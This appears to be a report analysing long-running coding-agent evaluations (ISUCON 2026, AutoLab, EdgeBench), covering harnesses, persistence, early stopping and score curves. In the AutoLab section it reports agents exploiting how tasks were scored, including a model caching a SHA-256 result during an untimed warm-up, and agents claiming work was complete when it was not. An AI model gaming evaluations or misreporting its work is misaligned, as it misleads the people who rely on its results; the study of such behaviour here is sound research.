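### The runner-up's score record

The runner-up team published a detailed record, *ISUCON2026 準優勝 参加記* (ichyo, 2026). The team gave the coding agent Claude Code a prompt prepared in advance, then mostly watched and occasionally asked questions. These are the main scores from its 82 benchmark runs.

| Time | Score | Main change |
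|---|---|---|
| 10:16 | 3,628 | Original service |
| 12:28 | 92,537 | Complete rewrite, with all data except images in memory in every region |
| 13:04 | 204,650 | Second Asian server brought into use, faster image signatures |
| 13:23 | 273,384 | Copying between regions given priority |
| 14:23 | 309,814 | Faster checks of uploaded images |
| 15:11 | 323,454 | Invalid uploads rejected early |
| 16:18 | 394,038 | Each login session managed in the user's own region |
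| 16:39 | 466,166 | Session records written to disk in batches |
| 16:50 | 503,172 | No change to the code |
| 17:54 | 475,546 | Final version |

Several of these steps depended on earlier ones. In the original service, the European and American servers waited 100 milliseconds for every database query. The rewrite removed those waits by keeping a copy of the data in each region. The copies then had to stay consistent, and copying data between regions became the next bottleneck.

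The team's first attempt to speed up the copying let some changes reach the other regions late. The run failed because the benchmark logged in a user in Asia and immediately contacted the European server, which had not yet received the login. The version that worked at 16:18 gave each session a single home region, which the other regions could query. The average login time fell from about 141 milliseconds to 45, and every region returned correct answers. Unrelated attempts would probably not have produced this series of changes.

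The score had been stuck near 300,000 for about two hours before that. After 15:00 the team wrote handover notes, set aside its earlier analysis, and looked for new ideas using only the access logs and measurements. It also began using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which proposed and implemented the three most effective changes that followed. Further tuning by the first agent had not ended the plateau, which shows that reconsidering a line of work is sometimes better than continuing it. We can't tell from the record whether the improvement came from the fresh start, the second agent or the logs.

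Human attention also helped. ichyo's questions, such as why one Asian server was idle and whether image signatures ran faster outside Asia, led to improvements. The European and American servers had newer processors, which computed a signature in 0.09 milliseconds instead of 0.59. A student team that finished 36th with 211,213 points reports learning only after the contest that the servers had different specifications (pirosiki, 2026, *ISUCON2026に参加して学生2位でした*).

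### The value of the last run

The jump to 503,172 in ichyo's record came from a run that only measured the disk. The same code scored from about 410,000 to 500,000, so the team could not tell whether its late changes helped. It rejected one that cut the time to export a user's data from 493 milliseconds to 35 because the score dropped 6%, although that was well within the noise.

The last run determined a team's final score, so each team also had to decide when to stop. ichyo's team treated earlier scores as draws from a normal distribution and calculated the score it could expect from its remaining runs. With one run left, the expected result of trying again is the average, so any score above average is worth keeping. With two left, the team should keep only a score more than about 0.4 standard deviations above the average, because it can reject the first result and try once more.

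The team's closing runs scored 464,451, 446,763, 468,954, 470,650, 452,697 and 475,546, with an average of about 463,000 and a standard deviation of about 11,000. If the service's scores generally have that average and standard deviation, a team that can make up to six runs and stops by this rule can expect to finish at about 474,000, which is 11,000 points above the average, without improving the service.

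The third-placed team scored 464,395, also about 11,000 points below the runner-up. If ichyo's team had stopped one run earlier, it would have finished fourth. AtCoder's final test prevents this kind of gain because contestants can't see the result and try again. ISUCON's organisers could do something similar by running every team's final service several times after the deadline and averaging the scores.

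### Months of preparation for an unattended win

The winning entry ran for all eight hours without human intervention. According to *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい* (laiso, 2026), it belonged to kawasy, a former chief technology officer of the Japanese company Wantedly, who had spent more than three months developing its harness. kawasy used Claude Code with a custom layer that kept it working in a loop, supplied prompts for the stages of the contest, sent notifications and used other agents to audit the work. The layer also included a tool for deciding when to stop, based on the score history and the time left.

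According to laiso, the winning service ran without the database. One server put all changes in order and saved them to a file, and every server applied them in that order to its own in-memory copy of the data. The agent also moved the web server's functions into the application and computed image signatures in advance. laiso considers these fairly classic techniques, and the runner-up's design was similar in several ways. As with ALE-Agent, the win depended more on implementing good ideas quickly and together than on inventing unfamiliar ones.

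laiso thinks the preparation was more important than the unattended run that got the attention. kawasy had practised on past ISUCON problems, written new ones, studied systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, and designed the loop that evaluated each change. laiso guesses that the models and servers for this work alone were expensive.

Human contestants also prepare, and nobody would discount Dębiak's result in the ten-hour Tokyo contest because he had practiced for years. But preparing a harness complicates a test of autonomy, because a long-horizon agent is supposed to choose its own next steps. When a person decides in advance how the work will proceed, who will check it and when the last run should end, the agent has fewer choices to make. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) argues for treating the model and harness as a single solver, and on that view kawasy's entry was fully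 autonomous on the day. It would still be wrong to credit Claude Code alone with everything the entry did.

Other teams let agents write nearly all their code but stayed involved. pirosiki's team chose the general direction and urged the agent on when it seemed reluctant. After seeing the winner's result, pirosiki concluded that giving instructions at each stage had been too slow. *ISUCON 2026 リアクティブ二子玉川～♪ ブログ #ISUCON* (ikura-hamu, 2026) describes how three people ran separate agents and borrowed the best ideas from one another, because a single agent can keep making small improvements and miss a larger one. They scored about 127,000.

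These results don't show that human involvement lowers scores. The runner-up also had people asking questions, and the teams differed in their preparation, their designs and probably their spending. The winner was also the best of 662 teams, so its success doesn't show how well a typical unattended agent did. A fairer comparison would give several copies of one agent the same new ISUCON problem and the same budget. Some copies would use kawasy's harness and others an ordinary one, and people could intervene in half of each group. That would separate the effect of the preparation from that of leaving the agent alone.

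## AutoLab: persistence against the quality of the first attempt

The winner of ISUCON 2026 used a custom harness to keep its agent working for eight hours. Many agents stop much sooner on their own, and some run out of time without submitting anything. Xu and colleagues studied both problems in June 2026 by running 17 models on AutoLab's 36 tasks in the same harness. They concluded that persistence predicts a good score better than the quality of the first attempt does.

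### A slow program to improve

Researchers and engineers drew the tasks from problems in their own work. Fifteen involve speeding up ordinary software, such as a program that sorts 50 million numbers. Ten are puzzles, seven involve training or running AI models, and four require fast code for graphics processors. The agent gets the baseline and a script for testing its changes, but it never sees the reference solution. Its final score comes from held-out inputs.

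Time limits range from 2 to 12 hours, but 25 of the 36 tasks had a two-hour limit in the later runs that Zheng and colleagues analysed. AutoLab therefore mainly tests a couple of hours' work.

To prevent cheating, Xu and colleagues had an agent look for loopholes in each task before accepting it. They also lock important files and check that each solution is correct. Li and colleagues examined 252 solutions, the best of three by each of seven newer models on every task, and found that 16 still exploited the way the task was evaluated. In a related experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to speed up SHA-256, a function that reduces a file to a short fingerprint. Its program computed the fingerprint during an untimed warm-up and returned the saved result once timing began. Held-out inputs don't prevent this, because the program sees the input before the timing starts.

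### Where the scale ends

The logarithmic rule given at the start of the report awards 0.5 for matching the reference. AutoLab's other rule measures how much of the distance from the baseline to the reference the agent has covered:

linear score = (b − m) / (b − r)

As before, b, r and m are the results of the baseline, the reference and the agent, and lower values are better. Both scores stay between 0 and 1. The logarithmic rule applies to 21 tasks, including all 19 on ordinary software and GPU code, and the linear rule applies to the other 15.

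One of the speed tasks is to compute attention, the operation with which a language model weighs every position in a text against every other. The text has 4,096 positions, and the program must not store the full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of weights. The baseline takes about 750 milliseconds and the reference takes 100 milliseconds. Claude Opus 4.6 got the time down to 18 milliseconds in its best run. The table shows what both rules would give for various times.

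| Running time (ms) | Logarithmic score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 0 | 0 |
| 375 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 18 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 13.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

On the linear scale, an agent would get more than half the marks for first doubling the program's speed and nothing for cutting its running time from 100 milliseconds to 18. The logarithmic scale gives equal credit for each halving of the running time, but the score is capped at r²/b, or about 13 milliseconds, even if the program could still get faster.

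On 12 of the 15 linear tasks, the score stops rising once the agent matches the reference result. In one of these tasks, the agent designs a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any 16 numbers in order. The baseline uses 80 comparisons, and the reference, a published design, uses 60. A network with 59 would score the same as one with 60.

These caps hide differences. In *DAGLoop*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the model GLM-5.2 in two harnesses, which tied at exactly 1 on five tasks. Scoring without a cap would separate such results, but one very large speedup could then dominate the average.

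The choice of anchors also determines how much each improvement adds to the score. Halving the running time adds 0.17 on the attention task. It adds 0.39 on a task that merges sorted tables, where the reference is only 2.4 times as fast as the baseline, and less than 0.04 on a Fourier transform task, where the reference is 10,000 times as fast. An agent that is good at finding the last factor of two will therefore look much better on some tasks than on others, even if that speedup is equally hard to find on all of them.

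### A quarter of the runs scored zero

Each model attempted each task three times. Opus 4.6 averaged 0.68, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.50 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 at 0.46. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged only 0.36.

The main comparison covered 11 models and 1,188 runs, 302 of which scored zero. The average score was about 0.41 over all runs and about 0.54 over the runs that scored above zero. Much of a model's average thus depends on whether it submits a valid improvement at all.

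Xu and colleagues read all 302 failures and sorted them by cause. Some agents ran out of time or context before submitting. Others submitted a solution that was wrong or no better than the baseline. A smaller number broke an explicit rule, such as a ban on a library function. The rest failed because of technical faults outside the agent's control.

Agents misjudged time in both directions. GPT-5.4 and xAI's Grok 4.20 often submitted after very little exploration, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, Hunyuan 3 and Qwen 3.6 Plus more often ran out of time. In nine of its 12 runs on GPU tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro spent so long reasoning between actions that it took fewer than ten before the deadline.

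On the attention task, Opus 4.6 made 44 rounds of changes and measurements in its best run. Kimi K2.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 reached 50 to 80 milliseconds and then stopped improving. Qwen 3.6 Plus found a better program than the one it submitted but discarded it because it wrongly decided that the program broke the rules. Grok 4.20 ran the test script once and stopped. Opus clearly benefited from repeated measurement, but its 44 rounds took only about 40 minutes of a two-hour budget, so the run is weak evidence that it can keep working productively for long periods.

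### Do agents score well because they persist?

In the plots by Xu and colleagues, models with higher average scores generally took more steps and ran for longer. But a stronger model may persist because it can still find improvements, while a weaker one that has run out of approaches to try would gain little by continuing. The pattern also has exceptions. One is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second with a median of 12 steps per run, against 57 for Opus 4.6.

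The pattern across models is even less clear in the newer runs. Zheng and colleagues calculated how many points out of 100 each model gained after the first 5% of the time budget. They divided this gain by the whole budget and, separately, by the time the agent spent working.

| Model | Median share of budget used | Gain per budget allowed | Gain per budget worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95% | 51.9 | 64.7 |
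| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 68% | 49.1 | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 46.4 | 78.6 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 99% | 43.5 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 41.6 | 122.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21% | 32.3 | 118.6 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped earliest and improved fastest. Early improvements are usually easier, which favours short runs, so Zheng and colleagues also compared all the models between 5% and 20% of the budget. Gemini still improved fastest, and GPT-5.5 came third. Li and colleagues report that both had higher final scores than LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which typically used nearly all their time. Across these seven models, hours worked are therefore a poor guide to the result. Both papers start from 756 runs of the same models and share several authors, so they are probably two analyses of the same data rather than independent confirmation.

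The quality of the first attempt is also a poor guide to the final score. Li and colleagues found that the first version an agent saved for scoring earned 84% of the run's highest score for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 53% for Opus 4.7. Multiplying these shares by each model's average peak score gives rough first scores of 0.56 for Gemini and 0.40 for Opus, yet Opus finished ahead by 0.739 to 0.652. This supports half of the June conclusion. But an agent can make several attempts before it first saves a version. Gemini built its program about seven times for each version it saved, while GPT-5.5 did so about once for every two versions, so some of Gemini's strong start came from iteration that the measure doesn't count.

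Comparing runs of one model on one task is a better test of whether persistence helps, because the model's ability is the same. In the matched comparison described at the start of the report, runs that continued rose 4.8 points above the level they had shared with runs that stopped. When Zheng and colleagues also matched the runs on recent progress and time since the last improvement, the later gain was 8.4 points, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 13.8. This doesn't prove that persistence caused the gain, because an agent that continued may have had a promising idea that the agent in the matched run lacked.

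How agents stopped makes that explanation less likely. Their current score did not predict whether they were about to stop. They tended to stop just after saving a version, and that version was a new best only 26% of the time. In 87% of cases, agents claimed in their last message that the work was complete, and they checked the clock at all in only one run in ten.

About 11% of the stops were accidental. The agent announced its next step and then ended its turn, wrote a command as ordinary text so that nothing ran, or waited for approval from a user who wasn't there. Another run of the same model later overtook 66% of these runs, compared with 46% of runs that ended with an ordinary claim of completion and 24% of those whose agent claimed to have reached an optimum or diminishing returns. Agents therefore have some idea of when there is little left to gain, though they are often wrong. The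 accidental stops come closest to a natural experiment, and in those cases the agents seem to have lost a lot by stopping.

Early stopping also flattens the average best-so-far curve. The curve's slope is the share of runs still working multiplied by the average rate at which those runs improve. Between the early part of the budget (10% to 35%) and the late part (60% to 100%), the share still working fell from 0.81 to 0.44, and the rate of improvement fell from 98.3 to 20.5 points per budget. On a logarithmic scale, 28% of the flattening came from runs that had stopped. Attributing all of it to diminishing returns would underestimate what further work could achieve.

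To test persistence directly, researchers could have the harness randomly accept or refuse an agent's decision to stop, then compare the final scores. There is little evidence of this kind so far. *Infrathon* (2026) has 25 tasks on improving the software that runs AI systems, with budgets of 12 to 24 hours. Zheng and colleagues cite three of its runs in which the harness pushed agents to continue after they had declared themselves finished, and scores rose by 7% to 25%. Researchers selected these runs, so the typical effect may be smaller.

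### An instruction not to submit

Xu and colleagues changed how long agents worked by changing the harness. They tested four models on 25 tasks with their default harness, Terminus-2, and with pi-mono and a modified version of mini-swe-agent. The original mini-swe-agent led models to submit too soon, so the team added a prompt that describes the model as an "aggressive performance-engineering agent" and includes the instruction "DO NOT submit at first pass". Under this prompt, the agent must keep trying until it has spent a meaningful part of its budget or reached the reference score. An agent could therefore stop at the reference score, which is 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, although a later line in the prompt instructs it to exhaust its reasonable ideas before submitting.

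The rise from 0.21 to 0.64 mentioned at the start of the report is the difference between Kimi K2.6's scores in pi-mono and in the modified harness. It is the largest difference in the experiment, and it overstates the effect of the prompt. Kimi's category averages imply a score of about 0.50 on these tasks in Terminus-2, the default harness, without the prompt. Roughly two-thirds of the rise therefore came from the switch from pi-mono to Terminus-2. The modified harness added about 0.14 to Kimi's default score, 0.13 to DeepSeek V4 Flash's and 0.20 to MiMo V2.5's. Some of these gains may also come from the harness's tools, since the software and the prompt changed together.

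Persistence also raised Kimi's computing cost per run, from about $0.40 in pi-mono to $2.05 in the modified harness. GPT-5.4 scored 0.03 less in the modified harness than in Terminus-2. It was the best of the four models in pi-mono, with a score of 0.50, but the worst in the modified harness. Xu and colleagues suggest that models with weaker first attempts have more to gain from trial and error, which is plausible, but the evidence comes from four models.

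If a few lines of instruction can make a model keep working, its score without them partly reflects how soon it stops by default. A company could change that default in training, and a user could override it with those instructions, without making the model any better at writing fast code. But an autonomous agent has to decide when a job is done. Someone who hands over a vague task and leaves for the day has good reason to care whether the agent quits after 20 minutes, and a test that forbids quitting cannot show this.

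The scoring rule also makes every early stop look like a mistake, because AutoLab doesn't count time or computing against the score, though a user has to pay for them. Li and colleagues put the average cost per run at about $90 for Opus 4.7 and $16.50 for GPT-5.5, without discounts for repeated input. The models scored 0.739 and 0.663, respectively. Paying five times as much for the higher score makes sense if the resulting program will run on thousands of machines, but perhaps not if it will run only once.

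Reporting both abilities would be more informative. In replays by Zheng and colleagues, Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by 9.2 points when each agent could end its own run. When the harness started a fresh run after every early stop and kept the best result, GPT-5.5 led by 3.4 points, though the interval included a tie. Much of Opus's advantage in the ordinary test therefore came from its longer runs. GPT-5.5's speed may also be partly illusory, because it produced eight of the 16 solutions that exploited the evaluation.

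Harness effects also occur outside scored tasks. In Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard*, agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5 did so much better in Claude Code than in the benchmark's own harness, especially after the organisers corrected some grading errors, that they declared the benchmark solved.

### Newer models and repeated runs

Li and colleagues ran seven models on all 36 tasks in June and July 2026, using Claude Code as the harness for all of them. Opus 4.7 had the highest average, 0.739, compared with 0.68 for Opus 4.6 in the earlier study. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was in both studies, rose from 0.50 to 0.652 with no change of version. The earlier study used a different harness, and Li and colleagues also told agents to save each iteration and keep a journal, which may have encouraged them to iterate. Gemini's gain is larger than the difference between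 the two Opus models, so their averages alone don't show that Opus 4.7 is better.

Li and colleagues, however, found only small differences between Claude Code and other harnesses. They tried two alternatives for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 and one for Opus 4.7. Averages rose by at most 0.055, the best of three runs changed by at most 0.035, and the models stayed in the same order. All these harnesses were mature coding products, which may explain why none of them caused a collapse like Kimi's in pi-mono.

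A harness can also be tuned for this kind of work. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 revise LongCat's harness over four rounds, using three of the system tasks. The revised harness included instructions for the agent to protect its best result and to consider, after every five saved versions, whether it was stuck and needed a larger change. LongCat's average rose by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on the other system tasks, but did not clearly improve on other kinds of task. In one case the reminder led the agent to stop making small refinements in Python and rewrite the program in C, which raised its score from about 0.37 to 0.68. AutoLab's task description calls for Python and its standard library, so this gain may count only if the rules are read loosely.

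Single runs are unreliable. The best and worst of three runs on a task differed by an average of 0.34 for Kimi K2.6 and 0.18 for Opus 4.6. Xu and colleagues report higher averages beside these figures than in their main results, so the figures may not cover every run. Taken at face value, Kimi's variation implies a standard error of about 0.02 for an average over 108 runs. That is small enough to confirm Opus 4.6's lead on these tasks, but too large to distinguish Kimi at 0.46 from MiMo V2.5 Pro at 0.45. A different selection of tasks would add uncertainty.

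Reporting only the best run would favour erratic models. Li and colleagues found that the strongest and weakest of the seven newer models differed by 0.237 in average score but by only 0.122 in best-of-three score. The weaker models could often find a good solution, but not consistently.

By October, other researchers were using AutoLab to test how agents should organise their experiments. Wang and colleagues' harness, DAGLoop, makes an agent test each design decision separately while keeping whatever that decision depends on. For example, if a new way of storing data helps only when combined with a new search method, the agent does not reject the storage method just because it brings no gain alone. GLM-5.2 averaged 0.646 in DAGLoop and 0.583 in Terminus-2. A third of that difference comes from one task, serving a language model to many users, on which it scored 0.738 in DAGLoop and 0.001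 in Terminus-2.

Wang and colleagues also removed the overall time limit for agents, so their results can't be compared with the earlier ones. But they did compare versions of their own method on six tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The full method averaged 0.537. A version that tested only complete programs, and not their parts separately, averaged 0.491 and scored lower on all six tasks. With two runs per task this is modest evidence, but it suggests that the score depends on what an agent learns from each experiment as well as on how long it keeps experimenting.

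## EdgeBench: separating learning during a run from repeated tries

AutoLab's results don't show whether agents that keep working improve by building on their earlier attempts or only by making more of them. ByteDance Seed, the Chinese technology company's AI research group, tested this in July 2026. It ran one model on each of 17 tasks both in one unbroken 12-hour run and in six two-hour runs with nothing carried over between them. The unbroken runs averaged 43.0 points out of 100, compared with 36.1 for the best of the six short runs.

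### 134 tasks and a separate judge

The 17 tasks come from *EdgeBench*, which has 134 tasks in six families: 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software engineering, 19 in combinatorial optimization, 19 in professional work such as finance and law, 13 in formal mathematics and 8 games. Agents get at least 12 hours for each task. Human experts worked an average of 57.2 hours, and a maximum of 320, on the tasks for which ByteDance recorded their time. Some tasks have an end point, such as finishing a proof or winning a game, but ByteDance looked for ones that no current agent could complete.

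According to the *EdgeBench* project page, 51 of the tasks are public. They include all eight games and 14 of the optimization tasks but only four of the 39 scientific ones, so outsiders can check the game results much more fully than the scientific results.

The agent works in a container, an isolated software environment that holds the task's files and some tools for local testing. When the agent submits a version, a server copies it into a different container, runs hidden tests there and returns feedback. Depending on the task, the feedback may be a score, a list of failed tests or a more detailed diagnosis. The server also takes snapshots of the agent's work at fixed intervals (every 30 minutes in one documented run) and scores them without showing the agent the results. Snapshots fill in the curve when an agent goes hours without submitting. With snapshots, an agent can also get credit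 for a version it later discarded, whereas agents on MLE-bench had to choose which version to submit.

EdgeBench's harness restarts agents after a crash and prevents them from ending a run early. Agents lost many points on AutoLab by stopping early, but this hardly affects EdgeBench results. EdgeBench therefore isolates learning better, though it is a poorer test of whether an agent would keep working on its own.

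ByteDance ran five models three times on every task, with these average scores:

| Model | 2 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

Opus earned 76% of its final score in the first two hours. By then, its score was almost as high as GPT-5.4's after twelve hours.

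### One long run or six short ones

Best-of-N scores also rise with more tries, so these rising averages are not evidence of learning. The restart experiment controls for this by comparing unbroken and restarted runs of Opus 4.8 with the same tasks, judge and total time. The model kept its files, feedback and history of attempts only in the unbroken runs.

ByteDance estimates what restarts achieve in less than 12 hours by averaging the best score over every possible choice of the short runs. Suppose the six runs on a task scored 20, 25, 30, 30, 35 and 40. One run scores 30 on average. The estimate for four hours is 34.3, the average of the better score across the 15 possible pairs. At 12 hours there is only one way to pick all six runs, so the estimate is their maximum, 40. The 36.1 figure is therefore an average of 17 maxima, each from a single set of six runs. If luck changed one of those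 maxima by 30 points, the average would move by 1.8.

Restarts alone reached 84% of the unbroken runs' score, but a single two-hour run would have scored much of that anyway. If a single run averaged 30, for example, the unbroken runs gained 13 points in the remaining ten hours and the restarts gained 6.1, a little under half as much.

The restarted agent could still learn, because two hours is enough time to write a program, test it and improve it several times. The 6.9-point gap therefore measures only the value of keeping work for longer than two hours, and the total value of learning within a run could be considerably larger.

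However, some of the gap may not come from learning in the usual sense. An agent that needs 90 minutes to read and build a large program has only 30 minutes left in each short run, and it has to prepare six times. A long run also keeps half-finished code, which is useful even if the agent learned nothing from writing it.

Two other experiments in *EdgeBench* help show what the agent needs to keep. In one, a harness called the Ralph loop started a new agent session at least every two hours but preserved the files and a progress log. On 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 with the loop and 42.6 in a single continuous session, while GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 and 26.1, respectively. The files and log seem to preserve most of what the agent needs, although the restart experiment used a different model.

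The other experiment varied the size of Opus's context, the text the model can consult directly. On 42 tasks, a version with a context of one million tokens (word fragments) led a version with 200,000 by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. If the longer context helped mainly by preserving lessons from early in the run, its lead should have grown.

The restart result agrees with the replays by Zheng and colleagues, in which taking time from a working agent for a fresh start lowered the score. It differs from the 2024 MLE-bench results, where GPT-4o gained more from six separate attempts than from one long one. Newer models may make better use of a long run, but the tasks and the scoring also differ.

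ByteDance tested one model on 17 of the 134 tasks, with one way of splitting the time. Two six-hour runs might have scored higher than both conditions, because starting over can help an agent that has committed to a poor approach. Repeating the experiment with runs of one, two, four and six hours would show how long an agent's earlier work keeps improving its score. Testing weaker models would show whether they benefit less from earlier work.

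### Twenty-seven improvements in 224 submissions

The history of a run can also provide evidence of learning, without extra runs. In the run that *EdgeBench* describes in most detail, GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions, and 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. If the attempts had been independent and equally good on average, only about six would have set a new record, so the later attempts were clearly better than the earlier ones.

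The task was to reconstruct the published analysis of the first gravitational wave detected, which came from two merging black holes. The judge gave the agent a separate score for each of five parts of the analysis. After about four hours, these scores showed that the agent was losing the most points on the black holes' speed and separation, which counted for 30% of the total. The agent recalibrated its physical model and raised that part's score from 64 to 89, adding about 7.5 points to the total. It then left the model alone and worked on the signal at one detector, which counted for 15%. That part's score rose from 47 to 95, adding about 7 points. Over the whole run, the total score rose from 42.8 to 67.0.

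These steps built on one another, but ByteDance chose the run as an illustration, so it may not be typical. Some of the progress may have been specific to this judge. The agent relied heavily on calibrating its output to the feedback, which ByteDance notes is no substitute for a coherent analysis of the detector data. Three of the five parts still scored below 60 at the end.

### A curve with three parameters

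ByteDance's most prominent claim concerns the average curves. *EdgeBench* reports that they follow a scaling law, a simple formula that relates performance to resources:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β)

Here S is the average best-so-far score after t hours. Smax is the level at which the curve flattens, tmid is the time at which the curve reaches half that level, and β determines how abruptly the curve rises. ByteDance calls this a log-sigmoid because it has a symmetrical S-shape when plotted against the logarithm of time.

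Round parameter values are enough to reproduce the results for Opus with Smax = 55, tmid = 0.8 hours and β = 1. After two hours, tmid/t is 0.4, so the formula gives 55/1.4, or 39.3, and the measured score was 39.0. The table compares the formula's results with the measured scores at six times. The last column uses a log-Gompertz curve, another S-shaped formula that starts more slowly and then rises more steeply.

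| Hours | Measured | Log-sigmoid, 55/(1 + 0.8/t) | Log-Gompertz, 54 · e^(−0.65/t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 39.3 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 45.8 | 45.9 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 50.9 | 50.6 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 51.6 | 51.2 |

Both formulas stay within half a point of every measurement. They differ much more at the beginning of the run, where the log-sigmoid gives 13 points after 15 minutes and the log-Gompertz gives 4.

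ByteDance compared several formulas on its complete curves, including runs of 28 and 72 hours on smaller sets of tasks. The typical error was 0.390 points for the log-sigmoid, 0.398 for a log-probit curve, 0.402 for a log-Gompertz and 0.404 for a Weibull. These errors differ by at most 0.014 points on a 100-point scale, which is too little to choose among the formulas. A straight line against the logarithm of time fit clearly worse, with an error of 0.717, so the curves do flatten on a logarithmic time scale. Opus, for example, gained 6.7 points when its time doubled from two to four hours but only 3.2 when it doubled from six to twelve.

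The most impressive-sounding statistic is an average R² of 0.998, but a high R² is easy to get with this kind of data. R² is the share of the variation in the scores that a curve accounts for. A best-so-far score can't fall, even if the agent breaks its program. According to ByteDance's announcement of *EdgeBench*, each model's average also combines 402 runs, which smooths out the long plateaus and sudden jumps in individual runs. On the six measurements in the table, even the straight line has an R² of 0.97. The fit improves as ByteDance averages over more tasks, but this would happen with any shape the tasks had in common, because averaging reduces random variation.

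Forecasting is a more demanding test. ByteDance fitted the formula to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest with a typical error below one point for every model. Such forecasts help in deciding whether to pay for a longer run. But Opus gained only about three points after that, so a forecast of no further improvement would have been off by about two points.

### The same curve without learning

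ByteDance also proposes an explanation for the formula, in which a task's score is the sum of many small units connected in a network. Earning one unit helps the agent earn the units connected to it. For example, a program that runs makes debugging possible, and a proved lemma can shorten later proofs. Progress requires both earned units to build on and unearned units to gain, so if the connections are well mixed, the rate of progress is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the share of the attainable units that the agent has earned.

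Time enters as a logarithm because ByteDance assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching needed, while the agent searches at a constant rate. This gives

dx / d(ln t) = βx(1 − x)

and the solution is the log-sigmoid. With β at 1, an agent that has half the attainable units has two thirds of them after twice as long, and four fifths after twice as long again.

*EdgeBench* states the conditions: no single unit can be too large, the network can't have serious bottlenecks, and the tasks must progress at similar speeds and reach their midpoints at similar times. The last condition looks doubtful because, after two hours, Opus had 98% of its final score on a vehicle-routing task but only 26% on one of the formal proofs.

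A process with no learning at all can produce exactly the same formula. Suppose that an agent makes independent attempts at tasks it can only pass or fail, and that its success rate λ per hour differs between tasks. The chance that it is still failing a given task after t hours is e^(−λt). If the rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.25 per hour, so that hard tasks outnumber easy ones, the average chance of success by time t is

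1 − 0.8/(0.8 + t) = 1/(1 + 0.8/t)

Multiplying this by 55 points gives the log-sigmoid in the table. ByteDance instead associates blind retrying with the Weibull curve and treats that curve's slightly worse fit as evidence against blind retrying. The association is correct for repeated attempts at one task with a fixed chance of success, but not for an average over tasks of different difficulty.

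The curve's shape therefore can't show whether agents learn, so the evidence for learning has to come from the restart experiment. ByteDance acknowledges that the fits can't distinguish the log-sigmoid from the log-probit and that it prefers the log-sigmoid because of the proposed mechanism. The formula summarizes these averages well, but calling it a law of learning claims too much. ByteDance also cautions that Smax describes the score attainable over the fitted period and may not be a permanent limit.

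### A doubling every three months

ByteDance also measured how quickly successive models improve during a run. It selected 18 tasks on which models had similar scores on their first attempt, 6.87 on average, and defined learning speed as the points gained in two hours. This gain increased about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). In a trend fitted to the two leading models at each release date, the gain doubles roughly every three months.

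Choosing tasks with similar first scores reduces the effect of the models' prior knowledge, but doesn't remove it. A model may submit a crude program first to test how the judge works, then submit a simulated annealing program it could have written at the start. Its score would rise steeply although it had learned little from the feedback. If newer models can already use more techniques, they would appear to learn faster on this measure.

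*EdgeBench* reports that newer models didn't consistently submit more often, but a larger share of their submissions set a new best, which is some evidence that they used each attempt better. But the share also depends on how many attempts a model makes, because records become rarer as a run goes on. Ten independent attempts set about three records on average, or 29% of attempts, while 100 set about five, or 5%. In the 12-hour runs, GPT-5.4 had the highest share of successful submissions but finished third.

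The trend can't continue for long on these tasks, because a model that starts near 7 points can gain at most 93. A model that gained 25 points in two hours would have room for fewer than two more doublings. ByteDance ran the restart comparison only on Opus 4.8, so nobody knows how much of the increase in speed would remain under that comparison. Still, successive models got much more out of two hours on these 18 tasks, which is important even if some of the gain comes from prior knowledge.

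### Scoring the whole run

The five models on EdgeBench rank in the same order after two hours as after twelve. On other tasks, the winner depends on when the run ends. Bespoke Labs' *Introducing AutoResearchExam* (2026) describes a test of open-ended machine-learning research in which GPT-6 Astra led for most of the run and Claude Fable overtook it near the end.

One alternative is to score the whole best-so-far curve. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, do this for black-box optimization, in which an agent proposes a design or a set of settings and learns only how well it performs. Their score is

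S = 0.7 × (average best-so-far quality) + 0.3 × (final quality)

Suppose two agents can each test ten candidates. The first reaches a quality of 0.6 on its first test and never improves, so it scores 0.6. The second stays at zero for five tests, then finds a candidate with a quality of 0.9. Its average is 0.45 and its final quality is 0.9, which gives it a lower score of 0.585 even though it finishes with a much better candidate.

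This rule makes sense if each test is expensive or the user may have to stop early. It is less suitable for an overnight job, where the user has no use for the intermediate versions. Chen and colleagues also measure a run's length by the number of tests, between 25 and 200 in the main experiments, and don't count reasoning or local computation. An agent could think for a week between tests without lowering its score. If it stops early, its last result fills the rest of the curve, so it loses only the improvement it might have made by continuing.

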